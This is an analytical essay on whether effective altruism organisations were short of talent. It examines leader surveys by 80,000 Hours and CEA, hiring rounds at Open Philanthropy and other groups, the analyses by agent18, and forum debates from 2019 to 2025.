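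80,000 Hours could think of reasons for high rates. A project might fail without the right person, or someone hired today might train and recruit others later. But it put little weight on the 41%, partly because the question was confusing. Some respondents said they saw little value in a second person with the same skills, but they were supposed to count the good that person could do anywhere in the community, not just at their own organisation. This misunderstanding could change the result a lot. If respondents gave the second person half the value of the first, the same two-year answer implies a rate of 22%.

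### A replacement question

For a future survey, 80,000 Hours drafted a question in which a genie offers a choice to a leader who is about to hire. The genie can create one extra applicant, who is better than the next-best applicant by the same percentage as the last recruit seemed to be before being hired. Alternatively, it can give a sum of money to any people or organisations the leader names. The leader says what sum would make the two options equally good.

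This draft avoids several of the earlier problems. Leaders would be valuing a promising applicant rather than a colleague with a known record, and the money could go wherever it would do the most good. They would also be comparing two gains. The old question compared losing a person with gaining money, and people often value losses and gains differently. However, 80,000 Hours had not yet tested the draft, and it recognised that a more complicated question is harder to answer intuitively, which could make the results less reliable. Jon Behar, commenting on the October post, preferred to ask how difficult jobs were to fill and how pay compared with what staff could earn elsewhere. Such questions are easier to answer and could reveal a shortage, but the answers would not show whether a candidate should take a job or donate.

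In its report on the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours told readers unsure about their fit that the results suggested "huge value" in finding out. By May 2019, it still believed that some of these jobs did a great deal of good, but mostly for reasons other than the survey, and it advised against relying on the figures for career decisions. It considered them somewhat relevant to recent hires who were thinking of leaving to earn money to donate to the same organisation, and less relevant to people choosing between working there and donating to it. It advised everyone else to consider instead how much good an organisation does, how well the job suits them and how much career capital it offers (skills, credentials and contacts that make later work more effective).

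## Did the stated needs predict who was hired?

If leaders' answers are to guide careers, the skills they name in one year should show up in hiring over the next few. A fair test would count, for each skill, the posts opened, the qualified applicants for each post and the people hired. The number of posts would show whether employers wanted the skill enough to pay for it, while the numbers of qualified applicants and failed searches would show whether it was scarce. The test would also need these counts for skills that few leaders named, since almost every employer finds some posts hard to fill.

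Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the stated needs predicted who was hired. 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) released totals, not each organisation's answers, and few organisations released figures on their applicants. The remaining evidence is one blogger's attempt, some accounts of particular hiring rounds, and the changes in leaders' answers from year to year.

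### Checking one organisation at a time

The blogger agent18 had followed 80,000 Hours' advice since 2017 and was about to study statistics to apply for research posts. Then agent18 came across organisations that said they had plenty of good applicants. In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020), agent18 looked for employers who could not find people with skills that leaders had named most often, and concluded that several organisations were not short of talent.

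A reader objected that the essay mixed survey answers with rejection rates, which test different claims. The reader also pointed out that a shortage only makes sense at a given salary, because an organisation that cannot find a researcher at one salary might find several at twice that. agent18 came to regard the first essay as a failure and tried again in *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020), asking more narrowly whether organisations filled the posts they advertised, whether they had many good candidates, and whether a lack of money stopped them hiring. agent18 had no figures on salaries and left salaries out of the analysis.

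| Round | Places | Finalists | Taken on | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, research analysts, 2018 | 5 | 17 | 5 | under 5% |
| Effective Altruism Foundation, researcher and operations, 2018 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3% |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, programme for founders, 2019 | about 20 | 27 | 17 | 11.7% |
| A fish welfare charity, researcher and welfare specialist, 2019 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.4% |

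Only Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, told agent18 that it would have taken more people if the candidates had been better. This fits the surveys, in which leaders put founding new organisations among the community's top seven needs in both 2018 and 2019. But the programme received about 2,000 applications in 2020, more than ten times as many as the year before, so any shortage of founders may have been brief.

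The acceptance rates are harder to interpret because they reflect how many people applied, not how many could have done the job. agent18 was unsure what to conclude from them, and one forum member noted that Walmart's acceptance rate in Washington, DC, was about 2.6%. The Open Philanthropy figure probably understates the competition, because agent18 seems to have divided the five hires by the hundred or so strongest applicants rather than by everyone who applied.

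The check provides almost no evidence about AI safety research, because agent18 found no hiring rounds to examine at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). MIRI fell $250,000 short of its $1.2 million fundraising target in 2018 and $400,000 short of its $1 million target in 2019. But it was raising part of that money for reserves, so the shortfalls do not show that it had to turn anyone away.

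agent18 found slightly more on AI policy, which is one part of the government and policy expertise that leaders most often wanted for the community. The 80,000 Hours job board had listed about ten AI policy posts in three months, including internships, or at most 40 a year. The US Defense Department's AI centre had supposedly wanted hundreds of people. Judging by LinkedIn, it had hired about 40 in two years, and agent18 guessed that ten of them worked on policy. These counts miss people who come to influence AI policy from more general government jobs, and leaders may have had other kinds of policy in mind as well. They still suggest that few employers were advertising for AI policy specialists.

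### Five hires from more than a hundred strong applicants

Open Philanthropy's search is the best documented. In 2017, leaders named generalist research at least as often as any other skill their own organisations needed, and Open Philanthropy made hiring generalist researchers a priority for 2018. *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* describes a search that began in February and ended with five new researchers by December.

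Luke Muehlhauser, who led the search for Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims. Candidates went through a résumé screen, three paid tests and an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 to a paid three-month trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of the 12, and another applicant who did so well on the tests that no trial was needed.

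Muehlhauser thought the pool of available people was strong, but that Open Philanthropy's ability to assess and use them was weak. Managers usually could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work, such as judging how well past grants had turned out, was new to the organisation, so it had no finished examples to show people and no settled idea of what good work looked like. He thought preparing the examples and training materials could take years. He suspected several of the rejected candidates could excel there later.

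The survey answers had correctly indicated whom Open Philanthropy would try to hire, but were a poor guide to whether it needed more applicants. It still had to work to attract good ones. Of the 58 people who did best on the tests, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in the organisation's existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach. Muehlhauser thought three of the five people hired might not have applied without personal encouragement. An employer with fewer contacts might have had a much weaker pool of applicants.

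Other organisations also reported plenty of good candidates. Peter Hurford, who hired for Rethink Priorities and two related charities, was "completely overwhelmed with high-quality applicants" and said money and management capacity limited growth more than a lack of applicants did. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to poverty relief, said money was by far its main limit.

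*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes applying for 20 positions in 12 months, mostly in long-term causes and movement building, and receiving no offers. The writer had understood the movement to be desperate for people, and would have explored other careers sooner if they had known how competitive the jobs were. According to agent18, the post received more votes than any other on the forum up to that time.

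One person's rejections cannot show whether employers were short of anything, and they are weak evidence even about that person. If each application has a 5% chance of success and the results are independent, there is a 36% chance that 20 applications will all fail. If each has a 10% chance, there is still a 12% chance that all 20 will fail. Another forum member applied unsuccessfully for about 23 roles before receiving two offers.

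In May 2019, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 20 effective altruism organisations together opened 20 to 40 positions a year, fewer than a single large consulting firm, and accepted under 10% of applicants. In October 2018, it had estimated 30 to 50 hires over the previous year. It did not break either figure down by skill, so neither can be compared with the rankings.

### Operations and web development

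Leaders' answers also changed quickly. Organisations wanted web developers in 2016, but in 2017 web development was near the bottom of the list. This may simply be because the first survey offered six kinds of role and the second offered 19.

The changes for operations are harder to explain this way. Operations had 23 mentions in 2017 and came first with 41 in 2018, counting leaders' answers about both their own organisations and the whole community. In 2019 it fell by 16, to about 25, on CEA's rescaled figures. Each respondent could name it at most twice, so at least nine people account for the rise and at least eight for the fall, whether they changed their minds or replaced respondents who thought differently.

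The shortage may have eased. In March 2018, 80,000 Hours published an article calling operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks. A year later it added a note that the article was "somewhat out of date" because the job market had changed. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours reported that some positions that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. CEA thought the 2019 result could mean the gap was closing.

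Leaders still wanted operations staff for their own organisations. In the 2019 rankings that agent18 compiled, operations ranked second among the needs of respondents' own organisations but outside the top seven for the community. CEA suggested that leaders might have overestimated how far the gap had closed at other organisations.

The respondents had changed too. Open Philanthropy went from four respondents to six and FHI from two to four, while GiveWell, OpenAI and Rethink Charity dropped out. Overlapping labels may also have added to the earlier rise. In leaders' answers about their own organisations, office managers ranked just above operations in 2017 but were not in the top seven in 2018, so some respondents may have chosen a different label for similar work. Relabelling cannot explain the change in 2019, because mentions of both fell. The 80,000 Hours article also came out three months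 before the 2018 survey and may have prompted respondents to mention operations.

Most likely, hiring did become easier, but leaders' opinions changed more than the job market did. We can't tell how much more without counts of posts and qualified applicants. For career planning, the speed of the change matters more than its cause. The 2018 survey asked what organisations and the community would need over the next five years, but mentions of operations fell by about two fifths after only one year. Some other answers were much steadier, with government and policy expertise ranked first for the community every year from 2017 to 2019 and management always in the top four.

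### Why organisations turned people away

Organisations may have reported a shortage while rejecting strong applicants partly because they were short of senior people and had too many junior ones. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) made this argument about organisations focused on the long-term future. According to the commenter, they would take almost anyone who could run a research group or manage an organisation's operations, because such people need little supervision and can often supervise others. Few recent graduates can do these jobs, and fewer can prove it. Junior posts have broader requirements, but each junior needs a manager's time, and no manager can train dozens of people at once.

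The commenter imagined Alice, a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that the movement needs talented people, leaves a promising career and spends time applying for jobs without success. To help people like Alice, employers could say exactly whom they would always hire, and publish how many people apply for each junior post.

Hurford's experience doesn't fit this account, because Hurford was also turning away strong senior applicants. The commenter accepted that organisations with other priorities might differ. Later evidence from AI safety supports the distinction. John Teichman's interviews in 2025 found employers short of people who could supervise others.

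CEA's 2019 survey points to the same limit. Of the 17 published comments on what held organisations back besides money and talent, 11 mentioned managing, mentoring, training or onboarding staff. One respondent said learning to do new kinds of work, and training people to do it, held the organisation back "much more than the availability of good candidates". Another organisation had frozen hiring because it had no permanent chief executive.

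These comments are hard to reconcile with the survey's ratings. On the 2019 scale for talent constraint, organisations were supposed to choose 1, the lowest score, if they could hire many outstanding candidates once they had the money or the capacity to absorb them. An employer limited only by management capacity should therefore have chosen 1. But the 2018 average was equivalent to 3.8 out of 5 on this scale, and CEA found very little change in 2019. Either many leaders also lacked suitable candidates, or they did not apply the definition strictly. Some may have counted a shortage of managers as a talent shortage, which would be reasonable, since management was near the top of their lists.

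The capacity to assess applicants is a separate limit. Open Philanthropy needed months to assess them, even with a dozen people working in its office. By 2020, members of the movement had proposed so many limits that Agarwalla compiled them in *Collection of constraints in EA* (2020). The list included posts that described the movement as short of vetting, useful connections and willingness to take risks.

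### What did 80,000 Hours mean by a talent gap?

In its November 2018 list of nine misconceptions, 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame for the confusion. Its main correction was that fields are short of specific skills, not of talented people in general. Narrower requirements are harder to fill, so a talent gap may itself be evidence that most people can't easily help. A typical application process accepts 1% to 10% of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire as usual would accept 3% to 30% and still reject most of them.

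It also put figures on one leader's 2017 point that existing staff expect any rise offered to recruits. If an organisation gives ten equally paid staff a 10% rise to attract an eleventh, the new person effectively costs about twice the old salary. This explains why an employer might leave a post empty, but the shortage then depends partly on what the employer is willing to spend, as agent18's reader had said.

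The correction makes the claim more accurate but harder to test. If employers can be short of a skill while rejecting 97% of applicants, a high rejection rate is not evidence against a shortage. Better evidence of a shortage would be posts that stay empty, or employers who hire people below the standard they wanted. 80,000 Hours suggested that organisations publish their ratios of applicants to hires. This would help applicants judge their chances, but it would not show whether a skill was scarce.

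Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, thought the new wording could mislead people just as the old wording had. In *The career and the community* (2019), he wrote that "talent-constrained" had led recent graduates to seek jobs they could not get, and that some had become disillusioned with the movement. In his view, graduates who now heard that the movement lacked skills might neglect credentials and contacts, which can matter as much.

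Ngo did not think better articles would be enough. The people who gave career advice and grants were older, well connected and often employed at effective altruism organisations, so newcomers came to see jobs there as the most desirable. Each organisation also had a reason to encourage as many applications as possible. More applications made the jobs more selective and therefore more prestigious. Ngo had expected AI safety to be easy to enter but could not recall an 80,000 Hours article that said so; the impression had come mostly from other students. This is one person's memory, but it suggests how a survey of a few dozen leaders could shape the expectations of people who never read its caveats.

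In the 2020 podcast episode by Koehler and colleagues, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours described the movement's history in stages. He said it had first been short of money, then of people in general, and now lacked specialist skills and the organisations and managers to train newcomers. He thought coordination might be the next limit as the community grew. This account fits Open Philanthropy's experience better than "talent gap" did, but Todd gave it after the hiring rounds that had exposed the problem.

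### The argument in 2025

The dispute resumed in 2025 when Siobhan Ball, a jobseeker, posted *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* on the forum. Ball had applied for about 25 roles since January. Each had attracted hundreds of candidates, and one at Open Philanthropy more than 1,200. Ball asked why organisations still ran searches lasting months when so many good people were already looking for work, and warned that calls to pursue an impactful career could start to look like a pyramid scheme.

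Two 80,000 Hours staff members replied. Bella had run five hiring rounds there, each with 91 to 137 applicants. She pointed out that the organisation's job board listed 715 jobs, while perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists, so most of the jobs could not be attracting hundreds of applicants from that group. Ball answered that her figures covered all applicants, and asked whether any paid job on the board received very few. Bella did not know, because only the employers had those numbers.

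Conor Barnes, who manages the board, argued that the world's problems could need far more workers even if the movement's own organisations did not. In a later discussion he gave two reasons why excellent applicants fail: they often lack the skills and background knowledge a role requires, and organisations lack enough managers to take on more people. A forum member replied that employers who urgently need staff train people who are not yet a perfect fit, as technology companies did during the pandemic. Even if Barnes's explanation is correct, organisations with money should be spending it on managers and training.

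Ball also doubted that long searches found much better people. Another commenter agreed, pointing to measurement error. Even the SAT, a carefully developed American university admissions test, cannot reliably identify the single best student among good ones, and most hiring tests are probably less reliable. If an employer repeated its process five times and chose three or four different people, the first choice was probably not much better than the second. That would weaken one common defence of turning strong applicants away, but it would not create more jobs for them.

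One commenter who hired researchers said there were tens or hundreds of people they would gladly employ as researchers, but that it was much harder to find anyone who could develop a strategy for a particular research area and carry it out independently. This agrees with Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, in which leaders rated leadership and strategy highest.

The figures closest to a fair test come from animal advocacy. Lauren, who works for a careers organisation in that field, reported in the same discussion that it had published 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. It classed about 380 as high impact, based on who funded the employer and whether the job required a scarce skill. Employers had to advertise 18% of these again, compared with 2.5% of the others. A repeated advertisement is better evidence of scarcity than a count of applicants. But the classification combined scarce skills with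 particular funders, so the figures do not show which of the two made the jobs harder to fill. Low pay, location or unusually high standards could also have contributed. Employers filled, or gave up on, the other 82% of high-impact jobs without advertising again.

AI safety employers do not appear to have published comparable figures. The closest evidence is an April 2026 account by Kairos and Constellation, who found many qualified applicants for research posts but few for other posts. A simple way to check their account would be to look for repeated advertisements on AI safety job boards.
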